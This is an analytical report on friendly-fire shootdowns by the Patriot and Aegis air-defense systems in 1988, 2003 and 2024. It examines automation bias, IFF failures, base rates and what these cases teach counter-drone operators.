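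## The Patriot investigations after 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main missile system against aircraft and ballistic missiles. One setting lets it fire unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, and a US Air Force F-16 fired on another battery's radar. Much of the American investigative material is classified, and the public evidence is mainly official summaries, press reports, and articles by an Army psychologist who read the inquiry documents.

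### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming toward them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired. They had about a minute to make the decision.

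Patriot's software classified missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The board also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have set off a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the system before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded its codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted type that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, but the board judged that their absence made the accident more likely.

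The battery's communications equipment was in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The crew's only check was an IFF query, which got no reply. This was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the software had already counted a missing IFF reply as evidence when it labelled the track a hostile missile. Calling someone who knew the Tornado's return route would have given the crew independent evidence.

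Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified the track as its flight path changed. The crew couldn't have known that, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them.

The two governments emphasized different causes. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent. The British board listed eight groups of contributory factors, five of them about Patriot and its crew's procedures. It agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but considered the rules a contributory factor.

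### The Navy F/A-18

On April 2, two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier after a mission over central Iraq. According to Central Command's summary, described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command center, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading toward it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command center ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

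*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot crews since the late 1970s. He writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false track, and that when the Patriot missile arrived and no ballistic missile was there, its seeker found the F/A-18.

According to Hawley, the firing also resulted from a misunderstanding. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. When the missile track appeared, the tactical director at the command center said, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

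*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) adds details from unnamed Army sources. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion earlier in the war. According to the sources, the display gave the supposed missile a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself, and showed that several batteries were tracking it. The crew could have opened a display of flight data to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone checked.

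Another battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the second F/A-18 change from "unknown" to a ballistic missile on its screen. Riggs's sources say its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and held fire. They were farther from the apparent threat and had more time. The comparison suggests that checking the flight data could prevent a mistaken launch, but the first crew may not have had time to do so.

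The agreement between batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same kind of radar and software, so the same fault could affect them all. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the physicist Theodore Postol suggests that two similar radars tracking one aircraft could create a false missile target. If that happened here, the second radar helped to create the track that it then seemed to confirm. Postol calls this a guess, and it is hard to test because recordings are missing. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

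### The F-16 that fired first

On March 24, the day after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. In this case, the pilot mistook the friendly battery for an enemy one.

Official summaries include little detail about the Patriot side of this incident, including how the software had classified the F-16. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* describes the lock as preparation for firing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic, but gives no source. If that is right, nobody was at the console to accept or reject the software's classification, so the incident is not evidence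 of how much operators trust such classifications.

Friendly fire can affect trust between units. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* cites a history of the air war that describes pilots dropping decoys, maneuvering hard and calling radar planes for help when Patriot radars caught them. A pilot who fears a friendly battery may fly less predictably, which could make the aircraft harder for the battery to recognize.

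### What the crew decides in each mode

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's software picks out and ranks threats, but a person must authorize each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets its criteria unless someone intervenes. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where misclassification is more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. This changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because engaging a ballistic missile involves too many fast steps for a person to control each one. Kahn and colleagues note that automatic engagement was the default in official guidance by 2002.

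Hawley objects to automatic mode mainly because it gives a crew few points at which to influence an engagement without taking over. An operator who doubts one track but trusts the system against a salvo of missiles has no good way to act on both judgments.

Semi-automatic mode requires someone to approve the shot, but approval adds judgment only if that person has time, relevant information the software lacks, and the skill to use it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, and the most useful information was held elsewhere. If Kahn and colleagues are right that a person confirmed a wrong identification in some of the 2003 incidents, the Tornado is the most likely case, since the crew decided to launch, according to the British account. By Hawley's account, a Patriot in automatic mode shot down the F/A-18 when nobody had meant to fire yet.

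### Two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire rate of 18%. A battery may fire more than one missile in a single engagement. With so few cases, the underlying rate is very uncertain. Treating the engagements as independent trials gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%.

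The total also combines two labels with different records.

| Label on the engaged track | Engagements | Real enemy missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 10 | 9 |
| Anti-radiation missile | 1 | 0 |

One case can't establish how reliable the second label was. But the successes against ballistic missiles were no reason to trust that label, because recognizing a steeply falling ballistic missile is a different task from distinguishing between an anti-radiation missile and a descending jet.

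The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the engagements with the number of friendly flights. Wathen, in *The Miracle of Operation Iraqi Freedom Airspace Management*, counts 41,404 sorties in 720 hours, or almost one a minute. Two shootdowns in that many flights is about one in 20,700. The friendly-fire rate per engagement was still high because enemy missiles were rare.

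The board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. By the odds calculation used earlier for drones, a "missile" label would have an even chance of being right only if the system were 4,000 times as likely to give it to an enemy missile as to a friendly flight. This is a rough guide, since many flights never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. The board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error would eventually endanger a friendly aircraft.

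### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The board's public summary treats the incidents as complex chains of failures whose exact causes are often impossible to establish. It identifies three shortfalls.

The encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had made a determined effort to fix it. Air-defense systems also shared too little information. No links or software existed to exchange tracks properly between Patriot batteries, radar planes and Navy ships, and a battery could be "very much alone", although commanders tended to assume that these exchanges were routine.

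The third shortfall was how the Army operated Patriot. The procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missile engagements amid tens of thousands of friendly flights. The board recommended protected corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training.

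The board therefore treated trust in automation as one part of one shortfall. It also judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, because eight of the nine missile engagements clearly worked and the ninth probably did. More human control might have saved the two aircraft, but it could also have slowed the response to missiles that commanders feared might carry chemical weapons.

### Hawley's case for automation bias

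In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air-defense branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. Hawley (2007) explains in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the team looked for the decisions that had made the shootdowns likely and left the step-by-step reconstruction to the official boards.

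The team traced the problem first to "undisciplined automation". Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without establishing what the remaining tasks were or whether people could do them. Repeated operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and operator training did not incorporate the warnings. Patriot's apparent success in 1991 also encouraged a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

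The second part of the diagnosis was automation bias in the crews. Hawley describes it in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) as "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", in which people cede control to the machine. The Army's board of inquiry had criticized training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgment and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

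Hawley concludes from this that an automated system operated by an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice, which is his best-known claim. The reasoning holds for a crew that approves every recommendation, because requiring its approval affects when the system fires but not what it fires at. But showing that real crews behaved this way would require counting the wrong labels they rejected as well as those they accepted.

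Riggs's reporting suggests that crews rejected many false tracks. He refers to hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, though some may never have required a decision. The day after the F/A-18 shootdown, his sources say, the same battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the command center. The battery had authority to fire, but its officers didn't trust the system enough to do so. The shootdown had just given them a strong reason to doubt it, but a crew that trusted the system without question would still have fired.

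In Hawley's view, the crews did what they had been trained to do, and the main faults lay in decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. This fits the Tornado case, in which both governments found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. It fits the F/A-18 case less well, because NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, which the published summary did not specify.

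An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that there was enough evidence to abort after launch, but Central Command decided against disciplinary action. Hawley calls the board's reasoning hindsight bias. He had a stake in the argument, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but that warning came 11 years before the war, so it can't itself be a product of hindsight.

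### Bias and its rivals

The competing explanations apply unequally to the two shootdowns.

| Explanation | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty classification | Broad criteria matched a descending jet | Screens showed a missile where there was none |
| Failed IFF | No reply, and Mode 1 codes missing | Role unclear from the public summaries |
| Isolation | Battery lacked its communications equipment | Connected batteries reinforced each other's error |
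| Rules written for missile attack | Self-defense rules permitted the shot | Automatic mode fired once a launcher was ready |
| Uncritical trust | Crew accepted the label after one IFF query | Crew fired without checking the flight data |

Faulty classification is the only explanation that clearly applies to both incidents. Without the wrong labels, neither crew would have seen a missile to engage. That doesn't settle whether automation bias contributed, because such bias by definition requires a wrong or missing cue. The answer depends on whether a reasonable crew, with the same time and information, would have rejected the label.

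Less trust in automation might well not have saved the Tornado. The label, the lack of an IFF response and the rules all supported firing, and the crew believed their own lives were in danger. The British board also had good evidence that other causes mattered. A working transponder would have prevented both the classification and the engagement, whatever the crew's attitude to automation. Training that covered false alarms might have made the crew more doubtful, but they still would not have known where the Tornado was from doubt alone.

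The F/A-18 case is stronger evidence of automation bias if the flight data were available and would have exposed the error, as they seem to have done for the battery farther south. But in Hawley's own account of the order, the director wanted the launchers ready and had not decided to fire, so the director was not accepting the label uncritically. The director's mistake was forgetting, or not knowing, that the batteries were in automatic mode, an error researchers call mode confusion. Better calibrated trust in the classifier would not necessarily prevent it.

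The isolation explanation also has limits. More communication would probably have helped the Tornado crew, but in the F/A-18 case communication spread a mistake and made people surer of it. A network helps more when it provides different evidence, such as a flight plan or a report from a radar plane, than when it provides the same classification from another Patriot.

Automation bias therefore plausibly contributed to both shootdowns, but it has not been shown to be the sole cause of either. The evidence for it is stronger in the Army as a whole, which taught crews to trust a system with known errors, than in any one operator's decision. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal paper written six months after the invasion, supports this reading. It reports that crews knew little about the settings that controlled how Patriot operated in combat, and that units in different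 countries did not tell each other about anomalies they had seen.

### What changed afterward

The quickest change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense, without approval from its controllers. Hawley considers this rule impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for crews to request approval. No more ballistic missiles came during the war, so the rule went untested. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in Iraq, but it also launched no more missiles, so this is not evidence that crews had become better at judging tracks. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

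Engineers later added a control called Weapon Safe. It replaced the practice of leaving launchers on standby and requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. This should prevent a repeat of the misunderstood "ready" order, but it does not give the operator any new evidence about the track.

In *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), the U.S. Army also announced satellite radios to connect battalions with higher headquarters and software to classify and match tracks better. The head of Britain's RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These measures address causes that retraining Patriot crews could not.

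Patriot instructors added scenarios like those of 2003 and taught trainees to question the system's labels. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) had warned that replaying the same surprises would not be enough, because the next ones would be different. They wanted crews to be wary without rejecting everything, a balance that was also hard to achieve in laboratory studies of training.

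Hawley's team tried a course built on supervised practice with expert feedback. He reports good results but gives no figures. Units gained access to extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. The Army also kept moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient.

Later tests were discouraging. In a comment that Hawley quoted in 2011, Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, concluded that Patriot now needed more operator expertise than Army training standards provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. The reforms had therefore not eliminated such errors, but Hawley gives no error rates, so it is unclear whether the reforms made them rarer.

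### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defense system. The two offer nearly the same range of automation.

| What the software does | Patriot setting | Aegis setting |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves identification to the operator | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Identifies tracks | Automatic identification | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines |
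| Picks out threats for a person to engage | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special |

The services used these settings differently. The Army made automatic engagement the default and drilled crews to react fast. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify an air track, which they can do by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. It also warned them that parts of the system could fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that organizations can bias similar technology toward either the machine or the human.

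The doctrines differ, but perhaps less under pressure. According to a 1991 Navy training manual they quote, a missing IFF reply may mean faulty equipment, and sailors should get more aircraft to look at the contact. If time is short, however, sailors "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Navy crew following that instruction might also have fired on the Tornado.

The comparison can't show which approach is safer because the two services defended different things against different threats, and nobody has published how many friendly tracks each system's operators judged correctly. Aegis ships have also shot down friendly or civilian aircraft, including an airliner in 1988. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts how an Aegis ship shot down one of the Navy's own jets.

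### What carries over to drones

A counter-drone operator may have no more time to decide than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Drones are much slower than jets, but radar often detects small ones only a few kilometers away. Their slow flight does help once a camera is on the drone, because the operator can watch it for most of that time. The Patriot crew had no camera image of the Tornado.

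The lesson about IFF applies even more to small drones, because most have no transponder. A silent transponder misled a crew in a war where nearly every friendly aircraft was supposed to have a working one. Broad threat libraries could cause the same trouble as Patriot's worldwide missile criteria, for example if a unit's library included every known attack drone when its enemy flew only two types.

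Counter-drone units will also have more tracks. Birds, friendly drones and hobbyists could produce many more ambiguous labels than crews saw in 2003, so it matters more to know how often each label is right at a given site. Units can't use Patriot's 18% for this, because it comes from two shootdowns by a different system in one short war.

Counter-drone weapons are cheaper than Patriot missiles and their targets are uncrewed, so a wrong engagement usually means losing equipment rather than lives. A counter-drone unit can therefore accept more mistakes than a Patriot battery could, but only when the operator can rule out a crewed aircraft.

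Frequent engagements would also let units learn faster if they recorded what each target turned out to be. With 36 mistakes in 200 engagements, the same 18% error rate as Patriot's, the confidence interval would narrow to about 13% to 24%. Units would need working recorders, which the F/A-18 investigators lacked, and a way to tell other sites about false tracks, which the Army lacked in 2003.

Training is probably the hardest part of the Patriot experience to apply to counter-drone consoles. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex job. A guard who works at a console for a few months gets far less practice than that. Identifying a quadcopter on camera may need much less skill than managing a missile battle, so the figure shouldn't be treated as a standard for every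 console. But if Hawley is right about poorly trained crews, a unit that can't train its operators to challenge the classifier's label shouldn't count their approval as a second check on it.

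## The Vincennes and Gettysburg investigations

The Patriot crews had little information with which to challenge the labels on their screens. The crews of two US Navy cruisers equipped with Aegis had more, but still fired on the wrong aircraft. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while the ship's own radar recorded that the plane was climbing normally. In 2024 the USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet while its crew wrongly believed that the systems for recognizing friendly aircraft were working.

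### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

On July 3, 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. About seven minutes later, Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Fogarty's team could compare the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship.

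| | Aegis recordings | Crew members' reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Rose from 900 feet to 13,500 feet, with no descent | Falling as the aircraft came close, with several people recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
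| Position | Inside its air corridor, about 3 nautical miles from the centerline | Veering toward the American ships |

Crew members had earlier read the aircraft's correct altitude aloud, giving it as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet in recorded radio warnings over about three minutes. According to Fogarty, the altitudes passed to the captain, Will Rogers, were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Rogers turned the firing key about 20 seconds later.

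The IFF code that an operator attributed to the airliner was a real reply, most likely from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and queried it through a separate IFF display. That display received replies from one area, which did not move with the selected aircraft. The operator left the selection unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so the display was still receiving replies from near the airfield after the airliner had left. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day also carried signals much farther than normal.

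The operator announced a possible F-14, and another crew member typed "F-14" beside the track on the large shared screen. The military code never reappeared. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that the officer coordinating air defense had a sailor check the airline schedule. The sailor found no flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Dubai was in a different time zone.

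A counter-drone console could make the same kind of mistake. If a radio receiver picks up one drone's control signal and the software attaches it to another track, the operator sees a genuine detection on the wrong object. A high confidence score for the signal would not reveal the error.

### Aegis did not label the aircraft an airliner

The Navy's investigation does not support the claim, made by Kahn and colleagues in their 2026 paper on West Point cadets, that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. They use the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do, citing a 2024 report that Kahn wrote with other colleagues.

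Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's height, speed, course and transponder code, but none of these identified its type, so people had to judge what it was. Military aircraft can also transmit in Mode III, and the U.S. Department of Defense report calls it the least reliable mode for deciding whether to engage. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking.

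Aegis listed the track as "unknown assumed enemy". An operator had entered that identity by hand because a task-force order required it for every track that originated in Iran. Each of the ten civilian flights scheduled at Bandar Abbas that day would have started out as an assumed enemy under the order. Aegis also had at least one automatic identification rule switched on, but it applied to tracks flying at 1,150 knots or more and could only label them "assumed enemy".

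Rogers relied on what the operators told him about altitude rather than considering the recorded data and rejecting it. The large screens could not show altitude in real time. It appeared on a small readout at each console, which Rogers habitually left to the operators. During the approach he was mostly watching the gunboats.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the Aegis data had been his only source of tactical information. More reliance on the recorded altitude would have helped. But the crew also relied too readily on another machine reading, a single Mode II code, so the case is not a clear example of either algorithm aversion or automation bias.

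### Scenario fulfillment and its rivals

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed so much from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas about a week before, and intelligence reports warned of trouble over the July 4 weekend. Iranian jets had flown during a battle with US forces in April. An Iranian patrol plane to the west seemed positioned to guide an attacker. On Vincennes, a gun had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment around the control room.

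In this account, the Mode II report turned a general fear into a belief about one aircraft. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the air picture up to date, became certain it was an F-14. Fogarty thought the coordinator then distorted the data to fit that belief. The coordinator testified to using every gap on the internal voice circuit to keep senior officers informed, and was reportedly yelling by the end.

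In the same report, Fogarty also raised two alternatives to the expectation account. The coordinator may have read out only the range, which listeners took for altitude, or may have confused the two numbers on the readout. A count of "11, 10, 9" could describe an approach in nautical miles or a descent in thousands of feet. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, the rate this mix-up would produce. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. The match suggests a mix-up, though round numbers could also match by chance.

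The figure of 7,800 feet that several people remembered may have another source. The airliner passed that height twice, once while climbing and once while falling after the missiles hit. Fogarty concluded that one supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet at 6 miles came from about half a minute after the impact. Witnesses who compared memories afterward could have come to place the figure before the launch.

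The crew may also have mixed up track numbers. Vincennes first called the airliner track 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from another US ship, USS Sides. Soon afterwards, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. One Vincennes operator called up 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the launch. The strike aircraft's speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 that crew members reported for the airliner. But its altitude does not match the 7,800 feet they reported, and Fogarty ruled out a related fault in which two aircraft have the same number on the data network at once. The similar speeds could be a coincidence.

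These explanations can combine. A misheard number or a misplaced IFF reply can start an error, and expectation can keep people from checking it. The second step is well supported. Rogers's main adviser on air threats passed on the report of a rapid descent without looking at his own console, which showed a climb. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the sailors who made the reports. Three other crew members agreed that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

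Not everyone accepted the F-14 label. One officer on Vincennes watched the altitude rise, stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. On Sides, about 18 miles away, two sailors took the track for a regular Iranian airline flight. One recalled that they had told a more senior officer, who did not remember it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the captain of Sides did not learn until minutes after the crash that specialists on the ship had recognized the commercial transponder code. Expectation alone can't explain the error, because people who had heard the same warnings about Iranian attacks identified the aircraft correctly.

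Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought that the last report of it may have been pivotal. Crowe thought that Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered and could have attacked from its true height. Crowe argued that the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy even without the F-14 label. If Crowe was right, the standing order on Iranian tracks and the shortage of time did more harm than any misreading. Rogers had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes when he decided to fire.

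The investigators mostly proposed changes to the display. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF listening area follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the words "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. Either change to the large screens would have let several people see the climb without relying on one voice on a crowded circuit. A counter-drone console could likewise show whether a track is climbing, turning away or slowing down, so that the operator doesn't have to remember earlier readings. The Navy's research program on decisions under stress found similar problems with memory.

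### How Gettysburg fired on two friendly jets

Gettysburg was the air-defense command ship for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts. The group was in the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen backed by Iran. The Navy released a redacted report on the incident in December 2025. Most of this timeline comes from Marine Corps Times, which uses Zulu time (UTC). It was already December 22 in the Red Sea when the ship fired.

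| Time, December 21, 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The strike group launches an attack on Houthi targets |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the data network that connects ships and aircraft, is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some strike jets to air defense |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two returning F/A-18 Super Hornets |
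| The next few minutes | A voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire for almost five minutes |

The strike group had already shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Observers on Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, but two jets were still in the air. They appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired a missile at each. The first jet's crew saw the missile turn toward them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly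 aircraft but did not fire at it.

The two launches came within about a minute of each other, so an immediate cease-fire order could have prevented only the second. The rest of the five-minute delay did no damage, but it left other returning aircraft at risk. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* says that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. This seems to conflict with the absence of an order, though the calls may have come from people other than the battle watch captain.

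Link 16 had come back more than two hours before the shooting, so the evening's outage can't be the whole explanation. But the network had worked badly for weeks, and the investigation also found a fault in the function that gives a friendly aircraft's position and identity. The IFF system intermittently displayed out-of-date replies, left out replies from its encrypted mode, or failed to match replies with tracks shared between ships. Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter and restored it only shortly before the launches, and the radar plane overhead had radar trouble.

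The sailors on duty did not know that IFF had failed. The investigation found that "expectation and false belief" about Link 16 and IFF contributed to the shootdown, along with distractions. A friendly jet should normally show up as friendly when IFF is working, so an aircraft that doesn't looks suspicious, but without IFF a friendly jet looks the same as an enemy missile.

### What a missing reply is worth

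A missing IFF reply is evidence of an enemy only to the extent that friendly aircraft usually reply. Suppose a ship has ten friendly aircraft and one enemy missile nearby, all unidentified, and the missile never replies. The chance that a silent track is the missile then depends on how often friendly replies fail to appear.

| State of IFF (illustrative) | Friendly aircraft that show no reply | Chance that a silent track is the missile |
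|---|---|---|
| Working well | 2% | 83% |
| Failing half the time | 50% | 17% |
| Not working | 100% | 9% |

A crew that believes the first row when the third is true would be about nine times too confident. A second silent system makes this error worse. If Link 16 also misses only 2% of friendly aircraft, independently of IFF, silence on both would raise the chance of a missile to 99.6%. If both systems were down, the chance would still be 9%, because the second silence would add no information even though it would look like confirmation.

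The Gettysburg crew acted partly because a cue they expected, "friend", did not come. This is over-reliance on automation, but not an error of commission or omission in the usual sense. It is unclear from the public accounts whether software or a sailor first labelled the jets as missiles, so a wrong cue may also have played a part.

Someone who has not heard about a fault can reasonably expect the equipment to work. Responsibility for the over-reliance lies more with the ship and the strike group. IFF had been failing for weeks, but nobody properly reported the faults up the chain of command. Navy officials later found the same IFF problem on other ships and said the service had spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown.

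The crew of the Vincennes also treated the airliner's silence as evidence that it was hostile. American ships sent the airliner nine warnings, five of them on a military distress frequency. The Navy had briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on that frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after takeoff to monitor the civilian distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Rogers could infer very little from the silence, because an airliner and an attacker could both be expected not to answer.

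With small drones, the problem is permanent. If one enemy drone is flying among ten friendly ones, and nine of the ten carry no transponder while the other always replies, a drone's silence raises the chance that it is the enemy only from 9% to 10%. A counter-drone console that shows "no IFF reply" in red would make that silence look far more important than it is. A better console would show separately whether the system sent a query, whether the drone is known to carry a transponder, and when the equipment last received a valid reply from any friendly aircraft. The time of the last valid reply could have warned the Gettysburg crew, provided that stale replies did not count.

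### Opposite errors in trusting the console

The Vincennes crew gave too little weight to what their console recorded, while the Gettysburg crew gave too much weight to what theirs failed to show. Telling operators to trust their equipment more, or to trust it less, would help with only one of these mistakes.

In both cases, other people had information that could have helped. The Gettysburg investigation found that sailors across the Truman group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, Task & Purpose reports, but did not use "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when someone is making a mistake. It also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. On Vincennes an officer did speak up, but the warning of "possible COMAIR" did not lead anyone to check the altitude. A counter-drone unit could agree in advance that when anyone voices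 a doubt, the crew will make a specific check if there is time, such as reading out the altitude trend or looking at the camera.

The crews' unfamiliarity with each other was another weakness. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and took no part in planning that day's attack. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion as contributing factors. It doesn't mention IFF or Link 16, so someone who read only the summary wouldn't learn about the false belief about the equipment.

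The official verdicts on the two captains differed greatly. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and Pentagon leaders said that no disciplinary action was warranted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Gettysburg investigation found that captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and the Navy had already relieved him of command. The verdicts differed partly because the investigations applied different standards. Fogarty emphasized the information that had reached Rogers, including the false reports. The later investigation judged the decision against all the information available to the captain, while accepting that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain a clear one.

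### What hindsight and redactions hide

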